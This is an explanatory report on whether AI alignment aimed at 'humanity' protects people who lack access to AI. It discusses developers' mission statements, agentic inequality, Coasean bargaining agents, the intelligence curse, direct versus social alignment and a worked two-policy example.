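# Who is protected when AI is aligned to humanity but access is unequal

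## Who counts as "humanity" and what access to AI means

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system pursue the goals or values that someone intends it to pursue. The companies that build the most capable systems say the purpose of this work is to make AI good for humanity. But people have very unequal access to those systems, and many people whose lives the systems change will never use one. This has led to a partly technical, partly political dispute over whether the aim of benefiting humanity covers these people's interests, and who bears the harm if it does not.

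A farmer in Burkina Faso who has no smartphone may still be affected by AI through her clinic. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, describes how a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to turn clinic registers in that country into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases and a gap in maternity care. Over 6,000 women had attended prenatal appointments, but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. If the farmer was one of those women, an AI system has processed the record of her pregnancy and may change how the clinic handles her next one. The team is still investigating the gap, and whether more women give birth with help will depend on midwives, roads and what the team does next.

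The rest of her case is hypothetical but plausible. Her lender uses an AI model to predict which applicants will repay their loans. The trader who buys her sorghum uses another to estimate the lowest price that farmers in her district will accept. Three AI systems therefore affect her health, credit and income, and she uses none of them. The clinic's system seems to serve her interests, the trader's clearly works against them, and the lender's could help or harm her.

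### What the developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI (2026) says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) "benefits all of humanity". It lists "democratization" among its principles and promises to resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic assesses its own progress under five headings, one of which is that AI's benefits "are shared by everyone".

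OpenAI has changed how it words its commitment to humanity. Euronews (2026) compared the company's 2018 and 2026 principles and found the promise to all of humanity in both. The 2018 text also said "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which borrows the legal idea of a duty to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the mission statement in its filings to a single sentence, changed "humanity" to "all of humanity" and dropped any mention of safety. Gioino (2026) linked the loss of the safety language to the company's restructuring as a for-profit business.

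Whether adding "all of" helps the farmer depends on how one reads the phrase. It could mean that every person ends up better off, that total gains outweigh total losses worldwide, or only that everyone gets a chance to use AI. If the lender's model cuts defaults and makes credit cheaper for most of the district but wrongly turns the farmer down, humanity has benefited under the second reading but not the first. A one-line mission leaves open which reading applies, and that is a distributional choice, meaning one that settles who gains, who loses and who gets protection.

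Both companies lean towards the demanding reading when they elaborate. OpenAI wants a future "where everyone can have an excellent life", and the web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* describes a future prosperity that "empowers every person to pursue a good life". These are hopes about the eventual outcome, and they give little guidance about a person who loses out before then.

OpenAI's goal as a company also differs from what it trains its models to do. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should instead follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave) and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, from the businesses and programmers who build on its models, and from users. OpenAI reasons that if models chose which instructions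 to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a respectable reason, and the farmer might well agree that no company should hold that position. But concern for humanity then shapes a model's behavior mostly through rules that somebody has written in advance.

Those rules do mention other people. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) aimed for models "aligned with the needs of users and developers" and separately committed to preventing serious harm "to users or others". A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* regrouped the guidance around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's agency, and act with care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom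 America, 2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the approach.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old text with the new. He reports that OpenAI removed a section headed "love humanity". The company classed this as retiring style guidance, but he thinks it was a mistake. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can. The move matters in principle because effects on people like the farmer would be side effects, but it is less clear how much it matters in practice. According to an AI model he consulted, the move changed nothing functional. The absolute prohibitions stayed the same, and he judges the two versions similar overall.

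### The people around a system

This report distinguishes four roles. The developer is the organisation that builds and trains the model. An operator puts the model into a product or service, as the lender does if it builds its loan screening on a rented model. (Confusingly, OpenAI calls such customers "developers".) A user gives the system tasks, as the aid team and the loan officer do. An affected non-user is a person whose life the system changes although they do not use it.

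Anthropic draws much the same line in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how it wants its models to think and behave. The document uses the word "principals" for operators and users, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from others whose interests Claude should also weigh, such as third parties to a conversation. "Helpfulness" in the document typically means helpfulness to principals. Others still have some protection because *Claude's Constitution* ranks being broadly safe and broadly ethical above being helpful. In a conflict, avoiding harm to an outsider should generally take priority over a customer's convenience.

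The outsider has no way to tell the AI what she needs. A member of the aid team who finds the dashboard misleading can tell Claude to redo it by village, but the farmer isn't in the conversation, even as a third party, and appears only as a row in a register. By Anthropic's own account her interests should count, but the model or the person instructing it has to work out what they are. The trader's system shows the difficulty more clearly. If it does just what he wants, it has what Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit call direct alignment, while social alignment would require it to also consider its effects on everyone else.

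Whether someone is an affected non-user depends on their relation to a particular AI system, so the term covers more than the poor and unconnected. A lawyer in Paris with the most expensive AI subscription on the market is an affected non-user of the model her bank uses to flag suspicious payments. Her subscription may help her write a good letter of complaint, but it gives her no control over the bank's model. People without any AI of their own are in her position more often and have fewer resources for dealing with it.

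### Benefit, protection and agency

A person can receive several different things from AI, and it is worth keeping them apart because they often come separately.

Benefit is the form of access easiest to find among people who don't use AI. Amodei writes that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in under an hour, down from up to a day. If faster reports lead to a faster response, villagers who have never heard of Claude benefit.

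AI can also protect people who have no access to it. In the same foreword, Amodei reports that cyberdefenders directed Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Anyone whose savings or medical records are stored on a machine running that software is safer once its maintainers repair the flaws. Access does not guarantee protection, however. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more heavily on AI for tasks they once handled themselves, which leaves them more exposed when the service is poor or stops.

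Agency is a person's real ability to pursue the goals they value in the way they choose. Sharp and colleagues use the word in nearly this sense, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, among others. The farmer has a formal right to apply for credit anywhere, but that right does little to help her borrow if every lender within reach uses a model that lowers her score and nobody can tell her why. She could even gain in benefit and protection, with a better clinic and a safer bank, while having less say than before over how she lives. Having a say also depends on being asked. Anthropic asked 81,000 people in 159 countries what they want from AI, but all of them were Claude users.

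### Ways of lacking access

Access to AI can mean access to a frontier model or to an AI agent. Frontier AI means the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not, so someone who buys the best product on sale may still be using a less capable model. An AI agent is a system that carries out many-step tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision. It might compare lenders, fill in the forms and chase the replies. This report uses "agency" only for people, not for this software. Sharp and colleagues point out that a working agent requires more than access to a model. It also needs software that connects the model to tools and data, and somebody with the expertise to deploy it. They use the term "agentic inequality" for the differences in power and outcomes that result from unequal availability, quality or number of agents.

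They divide missing access into two layers. An agent is structurally available to someone if a company offers it where that person lives, the rules permit it and the infrastructure can run it. It is accessible if the person can also afford it, operate it and use it in a language they know. They treat people who decline to use agents for ethical or practical reasons separately. At least seven situations fit within this scheme, and what would help in one is often useless in another.

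A cheaper subscription doesn't help people who have no electricity or internet connection. They need power lines and phone masts, which take years to build, usually need public money, and serve many purposes besides AI. Where the obstacle is money, a lower price, a subsidy or a free tier can work quickly. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for free and, as evidence of its reach, reports that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. This is weak evidence, because most of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000, and a service could have mostly users below that income without reaching any poor farmers. Free tiers also tend to offer a weaker product, and Sharp and colleagues think the likely outcome is broad access to basic systems and continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

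A farmer who speaks only Mooré, one of Burkina Faso's main languages, gets little from a free service that works well only in English and French. To serve her, developers would have to gather text and speech in Mooré and have speakers check the results. If she cannot read, the system must also talk. People who lack the skill to use a service also get little from it, but they need training or a simpler interface. Sharp and colleagues expect specialised technical skill to matter less as people come to direct agents in ordinary language, and they cite ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries as a parallel. Developers will probably find it harder to remove the need to know what to ask for and to recognise a wrong answer.

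Legal restrictions can keep people from using AI even when they have the money, internet connection and skill to do so. These restrictions may come from the user's own government or a foreign one, and only a change in the rules removes them. Company policy can have the same effect. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), for example, refers readers to a Supported Regions Policy, which governs where the company offers its services. People excluded by such a policy need the company to change it, or the law or risk behind it to change.

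A model's maker may also withhold it from everyone, or from all but a chosen few. People excluded this way cannot get access by paying or studying. Releasing the model will sometimes solve this. But if the maker is withholding it because attackers could use it, release might hurt the people who lack access. They may gain more if somebody uses the model on their behalf, for instance to find security flaws and get them repaired.

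People who choose not to use AI need alternatives to it, such as staffed counters and paper forms, rather than help getting started. Sharp and colleagues warn that if governments design public services around AI agents, citizens without agents risk being worse off. That would include people who refuse to use them. It can also be hard to tell whether someone has made a choice. A man who tells a survey that he has no interest in AI may have thought it over and refused, or he may have tried it once in a language he barely speaks.

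Removing one of these obstacles tends to expose the next. Sharp and colleagues give the example of a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone may run it. The developer can no longer refuse anybody, but computing power and engineering skill then become the limits, and well-resourced organisations have more of both. The farmer faces other obstacles first. Publishing the weights would not help her until she had a phone, a signal and a system that works in her language, and even then the lender's model would still score her application.

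There are three competing views on what unequal access means for alignment. The first is that alignment comes first and access follows, because a system nobody can steer endangers people with and without access, while a safe and useful one will spread with time. The second is that the alignment goal itself determines who is protected, since a system can do exactly what the people directing it want and still harm people who don't direct it. The third is that the danger lies in unequal AI agents, which may shift power towards whoever has more and better ones, even when every agent does exactly what its owner wants.

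## The view that alignment comes first and access follows

People who hold this view think that getting an AI system to do what somebody wants is a separate problem from deciding who should benefit from it, and that solving the second is worth little until somebody has solved the first. They can still care a great deal about access.

### Why steering might come first

If the lender in Burkina Faso lost control of its loan model, and the model started refusing applicants for reasons the lender neither chose nor understood, the farmer would be no safer. Even if her government passed a fair lending law and the lender wanted to obey it, the law would not help her until somebody could make the model comply.

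With much more capable systems, the harm could reach everyone. Even *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, an essay about what could go wrong after developers learn to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), starts from the premise that failing to control it would almost certainly mean human extinction. A commenter on the essay suggested that building an AI that does what is good for one person takes the same skill as building one that does what is good for everybody, because both have to interpret people the way they want to be interpreted. The institutions around an AI project would then determine whom it serves. If he is right, engineers can work on alignment separately from access. They would need the same methods for any division of the benefits, so they gain nothing by waiting for society to agree on a fair one. *Safe AI and moral AI* treats safe behavior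 and moral behavior as different targets, and argues that avoiding large-scale harm should take priority when the two conflict.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) builds on two theorems from economics that offer a model for this division of labor. The first is that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The second is that a society can reach any such outcome through markets if it first redistributes wealth suitably. Applied to AI, this would mean that developers build systems that do what their customers want, while the state taxes the proceeds and decides how to distribute them.

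The theorems hold only under strict conditions, though. They fail when one seller dominates a market or a deal harms people outside it, and they can fail when one side knows much more than the other, as the farmer's grain trader does. Goldstein and Salib accept this and rely on democratic governments to correct the failures. They argue that voters don't need to know the best policy as long as they notice when things are going badly and vote the government out, because its successor can reverse the mistake. A developer that trained its own idea of a fair division into a model would face no such check, and OpenAI doesn't want its models judging what is good for society. The argument's last step is that prices fall and tools spread, so people without good AI today get it later.

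### Keeping the word narrow

If alignment means doing what the operator wants, testers can check for it by giving a model a task and comparing the result with what the operator says she meant. This is difficult when the task is long or the operator can't judge the result. Testing whether a model is "good for humanity" is harder still, because people who disagree about what is good would grade the same answer differently.

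In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Barnett (2023) defends the narrow meaning for a more pessimistic reason. He thinks people who talk of aligning AI with "human values" conflate two claims. Developers may well learn to make AIs that pursue the goals people give them, but it doesn't follow that people will give them good goals. He predicts that people will mostly use aligned AI to increase their own consumption. As evidence, he cites a breakdown of American household spending in 2019, in which gifts and charity made up 3.1 percent.

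He expects the market to favor this kind of AI. Employers want people who will work for them, and would hesitate to hire someone who worked for humanity as a whole. Buyers of AI will probably feel the same way. An AI that serves its owner's wishes could still obey the law and ordinary moral norms, much as selfish people do.

Barnett therefore wants to define "alignment" narrowly, so that nobody mistakes control over AI for a good outcome. He accepts that solving alignment could do more harm than good, for instance if AI systems that can suffer turned out to be more productive. A reader objected that a broad definition would remind AI companies of obligations beyond doing what people want. Barnett replied that the companies already seemed to use the word to mean roughly doing what users want, with some moral norms and limits on harmful content.

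His figure for charity leaves out taxes, and households in rich countries give up far more in taxes than they donate. The omission matters because the people who put alignment first are counting on taxes to share the gains.

Another reason for not applying the word "alignment" to present-day products is tactical. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's worry that companies will use alignment methods to make their models extremely inoffensive, and that people frustrated by the results will turn against alignment as a whole. Casper agrees about the danger but rejects the idea that work on catastrophic risk has nothing to do with today's applications.

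### Cheap agents and the price of harm

If AI mostly serves its users' own aims, people need a way to protect themselves from each other's AI. Séb Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, thinks AI could also provide that protection. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could agree on a price for the pollution, without regulation, if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because someone has to find everyone affected, agree on terms with them and enforce the deal. Krier thinks AI agents could do all of this at almost no cost.

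In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent seeks access to a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent quotes a high price, and the truck's agent chooses a detour if that costs less. If a neighbor in labor needs the road to get to the hospital, the agents drop the price for her.

Agents could also act together. Krier imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents, who today would struggle to organize. Their agents immediately form a coalition and name a collective price. He discusses separately the case of a resident who holds out for an absurd sum. In a dispute over a new building, each homeowner would privately enter the least they would accept, and software would combine the entries into a single offer. Anyone who exaggerates risks preventing the deal and gains nothing if it goes through, because everyone receives the same clearing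 price.

In this scheme, the law sets the outer limits on what an agent may do, the company providing it adds its own terms, and within those limits the agent acts as its user's advocate. Nobody has to build an AI that can determine what is good for humanity. The state still runs the courts that enforce the deals, and it forbids acts that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing an engineered pathogen.

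Krier acknowledges that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights. To use invented numbers, suppose the detour costs the truck's operator $4, and the residents would want $6 to put up with the fumes. If the residents have a right to clean air, the operator won't pay $6 to save $4, so the truck goes around. If the operator has a right to drive through, the residents can pay $5 for the truck to go around. The air is just as clean, but they are $5 poorer. If they can raise only $3, the truck drives through and they breathe the fumes, although they dislike the fumes as much as before. In Krier's own example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs the cash now. Krier calls the starting allocation a constitutional choice and leaves it to democratic politics.

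For people who can't afford an agent, he suggests that governments provide credits for computing power or vouchers like Sweden's school vouchers. He expects the cost of this to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison with phones is weaker than it looks, because one side's better negotiator can cost the other side money, whereas a rich person's better phone doesn't make a cheap one work worse. A reader similarly warned, in a comment that the Cosmos Institute published below the essay, that a world of contracts for everything might favor the rich because they would have better agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi et al., 2025) also predicts that results will depend on how capable the agents are.

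Another reader of Krier pointed out that some friction is useful. Employers used to learn something about applicants from the effort they put into their applications, but AI now lets anyone send tailored applications in bulk.

Krier's scheme is still largely an idea, but it has attracted official interest. Obadia (2026) sets out a British public research program on agents that would find partners, negotiate and check agreements on people's behalf.

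### The intelligence curse

The argument so far assumes that somebody with power will want to share. Drago and Laine (2025) doubt this in *The Intelligence Curse*, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

They give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money as taxpayers or workers, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that lives on income tax gains from building schools because educated citizens earn more. A company that needs engineers pays them well. Once AI does the work more cheaply, the financial reason disappears for both. Many parents would still want human teachers for their children, but the state would no longer get a return on funding the schools.

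Drago and Laine take their model from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. They quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource incomes of slightly over $8,000 per person and were each ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies were generous because their rulers faced credible threats of revolt.

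Norway did well by another route, with a stable democracy and a competent civil service in place before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway, and they think AI would block other ways to escape the curse. Oil states try to build up other industries because oil runs out, but AI won't. Surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that didn't. They conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse, and want to strengthen democratic institutions and get AI into ordinary people's hands during the transition. They argue that access can't wait until alignment is done, because people without access may have lost the means to demand it by then.

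### Votes, pensions and ownership

Goldstein and Salib answer that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. If AI displaces most workers, most voters will demand redistribution. Leaders in a democracy have to satisfy about half the voters to stay in office, so if a single company owned all the AI, taxing it heavily or even expropriating it would be an easy way to win an election.

They also think the comparison with oil states misreads the theory behind it. That theory draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi, who described states that live on income from abroad which few citizens help to earn. A state that taxed privately owned AI at home would still depend on its citizens, because the owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. This is true, but it gives power to owners, and a clerk who has lost their job and owns no shares has nothing to withhold. Goldstein and Salib expect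 redistribution to spread ownership more widely, but ownership is unequal now. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes British research that found the highest earners held the most wealth and stood to benefit most from an AI-driven rise in returns on capital.

People may not keep their votes. Goldstein and Salib use a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites extend the vote because they fear revolution. The poor would not trust a promise to share, since the rich could break it once the danger passed, but a right to vote is hard to take back. If AI permanently removes the danger of revolution, elites lose that reason to share. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might instead give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, or that AI agents with goals of their own might come into conflict with rulers.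 Neither possibility would do much to reassure someone who puts alignment first, because widely available weapons would make everyone less safe and alignment is supposed to prevent AI agents from having their own goals.

The existing welfare state gives the optimists a stronger argument. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation could push wages below what people need to live on, as Barnett had already argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. (Goldstein and Salib are less sure, since people may keep well-paid work if demand for AI labor exceeds supply.) But public social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent, and much of it goes to people whose work the economy needs least, such as the elderly and the disabled. Barnett and colleagues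 calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult over $150,000 a year. They have an interest in the question, because their company aims to automate work.

The trend may be a poor guide to a world without jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that democracies share their wealth partly because national power depends on an educated workforce, which then demands a share. Welfare states grew while governments needed most people's labor. Pensioners are the closest available test of what happens when that need ends. They have stopped working and can keep a large claim on public money while they can vote, though most of them earned that claim by working first.

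The resource curse is also less certain than Drago and Laine's argument requires. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that the political resource curse may exist only in some periods, such as the years after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or only in some places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. One critic of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, which the essays discuss, differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

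As applied to people in established rich democracies, the replies seem more convincing than Drago and Laine's argument, although no country has yet stopped needing most of its people's work. The argument is much stronger as applied to people living under autocrats.

### What has to be true

The view depends partly on control methods working equally well no matter whom they serve. If protecting people other than the users requires different training from obeying users, developers can't leave that protection for later. Researchers could test this by training models only to satisfy their users and then measuring the effects on everyone else.

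This view also depends on the harm from delayed access being reversible. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* accepts that AI could produce enough wealth to keep everyone comfortable, but warns that today's differences in power could become permanent. In that case, people who got good AI ten years late would have missed the period when having it mattered. Once they had it, their agents would also need to match the ones that banks and employers use.

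Governments must remain able and willing to tax AI income after they stop needing most people's labor. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the corporate share climbs towards those levels while spending on citizens holds up, which would count heavily against their argument.

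Finally, people need a government that can collect the money. Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance to citizens of high-income democracies, and their own comparison shows why. They compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who live well on the work of others, but migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce and cannot get most of its welfare benefits. The farmer has no vote in the countries where AI companies pay most of their taxes, and in her own country the army took power in 2022. She might have to rely on gifts from abroad. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* suggests that these could be enough to end material poverty if growth is extreme enough. In its example, donors give away 1 percent of American billionaires' wealth after that wealth has doubled sixteen times, an increase of about 65,000-fold.

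## The view that the alignment goal itself decides who is protected

An AI surveillance system can do exactly what a government wants and still be deeply dangerous to the dissidents it tracks. Making the system more reliable would only make things worse for them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* uses a case like this to argue that AI safety itself requires such a system to be acceptable to the people under surveillance as well as to the people running it.

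People who hold this view agree that an AI nobody can steer is dangerous. But they doubt that engineers can solve steering first and leave the question of who benefits for later, because steering a system requires giving it a goal, and any goal counts some people's losses while ignoring or discounting others'.

### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call whoever creates, runs and controls a system its "operator". Direct alignment concerns only the operator's goals, while social alignment requires the system's goals to be consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

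They illustrate the difference with two invented programmers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data to avoid bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted wanted something else. Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people engaged on a social network. He learns that it is also polarizing politics and does nothing. The system does what he wants, so this is a failure of social alignment. In another version, the polarization dismays Mark, and the same system counts as a failure of direct alignment because he gave it too narrow a goal. The public suffers the same harm in both versions.

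Economists call the harm Mark ignores an externality, meaning an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor received compensation. Korinek and Balwit's examples include surveillance, manipulation of consumers, unfair discrimination against people applying for jobs or loans, and lower wages when AI displaces workers. Economists often treat wage changes separately because an employer or customer may gain what a worker loses, but that transfer is a reason to include them in a dispute about who bears the harm.

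Social alignment allows a system to have some external costs. A system that creates a lot of value may be worth running even if it displaces some jobs, and most societies let companies take customers from their rivals. The lender's model clearly imposes an external cost on the farmer in Burkina Faso if it scores her unfairly. The grain trader's model is a harder case because she agrees to the sale. By this definition, it may impose no external cost on her, although it might impose one on her neighbors if his purchases lower the price in the district.

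Deciding which costs are acceptable requires knowing what society wants. Korinek and Balwit's ideal benchmark is a society that can rank every option and operates the AI itself. Real societies can't do this. The Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under some modest conditions, the only methods of combining people's rankings that avoid problems of this kind let one person dictate the result. An altruistic operator could try to work out what everyone wants, but Korinek and Balwit warn that one who got it wrong would become a dictator.

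Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering, a list of comparisons that nearly everybody agrees on, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. A system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict the list. Society can impose the list on operators and rely on them to pass it on to their systems, but this works only if the operators comply and can control those systems. They therefore want some norms to apply to AI systems directly. They point out that regulators can check a lending algorithm for bias more easily than they can check the individual decisions of loan officers.

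The list gets shorter as the group gets larger. For humanity as a whole, Korinek and Balwit suggest avoiding extinction, keeping people involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons, and perhaps not replacing all human labor without making sure people have enough to live on. If the farmer's lender rents its model from a company in California, the only society that includes both her and the company is the whole world, where the list is shortest. The model could satisfy American norms and everything on the global list and still leave her worse off.

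### Aligned for whom

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and argues that it makes no sense to call a sufficiently complex system aligned without saying for whom. The argument starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, the difficulty of getting someone else to act on your behalf. LaCroix says an AI system can fail because its formal objective is a poor substitute for the real one, because people can't see or check what it is doing, or because it serves some people at the expense of others.

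Predictive policing shows how these failures reinforce each other. To reduce crime, police use software that forecasts where it will happen. Future crime can't be observed, so the software learns from past arrests. But arrest records reflect where police have been, so police following the forecasts return to the same neighborhoods and make more arrests there. The mistake harms the residents, who have the least power to correct it.

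LaCroix uses "shareholders" for everyone who makes, runs, regulates, uses or profits from a system, and "stakeholders" for everyone it affects. The most serious conflicts arise when these are different people. People affected by a system they don't use are typically stakeholders but not shareholders, so the system may be well aligned for the lender who uses it but badly aligned for the farmer it affects.

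This is also why LaCroix rejects "the values of humanity" as a target. If the phrase means the things that every person values, then adding people can only shrink the set, and nothing is left among billions of people with conflicting wishes. If it means general ideas such as justice and welfare, people can agree on them, but they are too vague for an engineer to train a system on. The first objection seems weak, because Korinek and Balwit's list requires only near-universal agreement and isn't empty. The second is stronger, because an instruction to be fair doesn't settle whether the lender's model should approve a loan.

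Someone who puts alignment first could accept most of this and call it a dispute about the word "alignment." Barnett's narrow definition already makes alignment relative to whoever gives the instructions, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage that calls systems "aligned" when they reliably carry out their users' tasks. But the choice of what to train for has practical consequences, because training a model only to satisfy its users does not directly train it to avoid harming anyone else.

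Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters whom an agent serves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings, a single agent serving everyone produced better results for the group than a team of agents that each served one user. Teams whose agents couldn't communicate collapsed completely in two settings, and teams whose agents could communicate still did substantially worse than the single agent. Part of this gap comes from the work of coordinating, which a single agent avoids, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of conflicting goals alone. The experiment also compared only ways of serving users, and an agent that served all of them could still ignore an outsider.

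### Fair principles instead of preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that preferences are a poor guide for aligning AI, even if it is trained on the preferences of everyone it affects. People want things that harm them, because they are addicted or don't know better. They have preferences about how other people should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt their preferences to what they have. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up with more.

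Adaptation matters most for people like the farmer. If asked what she wanted from the lender's model, she might say faster refusals, so that she could stop waiting and borrow from a cousin. A model that did this would satisfy her preference but leave her no better able to get a loan.

Gabriel also rejects the idea that developers should find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Even if somebody found it, they couldn't convince everyone, and building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He looks instead for principles that people could accept as fair even if they still disagree about morality. One source is principles that different cultures already support for their own reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. Another is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance",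 without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. People could also debate and vote on principles.

Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would probably want some human control over it. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In its strongest form, this would mean that AI has to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned. A chatbot that all its users loved would fail this test if it did nothing for people poorer than they are.

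Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, applies the argument to the common aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless". He thinks this aim gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that it neglects the need to justify the system to them. He proposes instead aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process.

LaCroix replies that a fair process can reduce conflict over who decides, but can't guarantee that the system's objective captures the decision or that anyone can check whether it does. People with more expertise and information would also have more influence over the process. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that supports this worry. It found that companies had produced the largest share, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

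### Two policies for a hundred people

Suppose 100 people live in a district and 20 of them use an AI system. The developer can train it to follow either of two policies. Policy X gives each user 10 points of benefit and leaves each of the 80 non-users 3 points worse off. Policy Y gives each user 6 points and each non-user 1. The numbers are invented. For simplicity, everyone starts equally well off, and a point is worth the same to everyone.

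| Who counts | Policy X | Policy Y | Better policy |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Users only | 200 | 120 | X |
| Everyone equally | −40 | 200 | Y |
| Non-users at 0.2 of a user | 152 | 136 | X |
| Only the worst-off | −3 | +1 | Y |

Under X, the users gain 200 points in total and the non-users lose 240, so the district loses 40 overall. The developer will notice this loss only if it counts the non-users too.

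A market could produce the weight of 0.2 without anyone choosing it. If a user can pay $5 for a point of benefit and a poorer non-user can pay only $1 to avoid losing one, a developer that goes by what people can pay will treat the non-user's loss as a fifth as important. Krier's bargaining agents face the same problem when residents can't raise enough money to keep a truck off their street. The two policies in the example tie at a weight of 0.25, so a developer could sincerely give non-users a smaller weight, such as 0.2, and still choose the policy that harms them.

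In every row, the system does what the developer trained it to do. Better steering would make the system follow the chosen policy more reliably, but it wouldn't change which policy the developer chose.

The example works only because the interests of users and non-users conflict. If X also gave each non-user 1 point, it would be at least as good as Y by every measure in the table, and the developer could safely ignore everyone but its users. People who hold this view therefore need evidence that such conflicts are common. The grain trader's model is a plausible case of conflict, since a lower price for him means less income for the farmer. But the clinic's dashboards seem to help both the aid team and the patients.

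### Sharing the gains later

Someone who puts alignment first might reply that developers should choose the policy that creates the most benefit and let governments redistribute it afterwards. This can't work with the original numbers, because X leaves the district with less than it started with. But suppose X gives each user 30 points instead of 10. The district then gains 360 points in total, compared with 200 under Y. If the government takes 16 points from each user, it can give 4 to each non-user. Users end up with 14 and non-users with 1, so nobody is worse off than under Y and users are much better off.

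All of this depends on somebody making the transfer. Without it, non-users are left with −3, and each user has a 16-point incentive to oppose it. A transfer of 4 also gives non-users no reason to risk X, because they would be only as well off as under Y if it arrives and 4 points worse off if it doesn't. A transfer of 6 would leave non-users with 3 points and users with 6, the same as users have under Y. Judged by expected points alone, non-users should then prefer X if the chance of payment is better than two in three.

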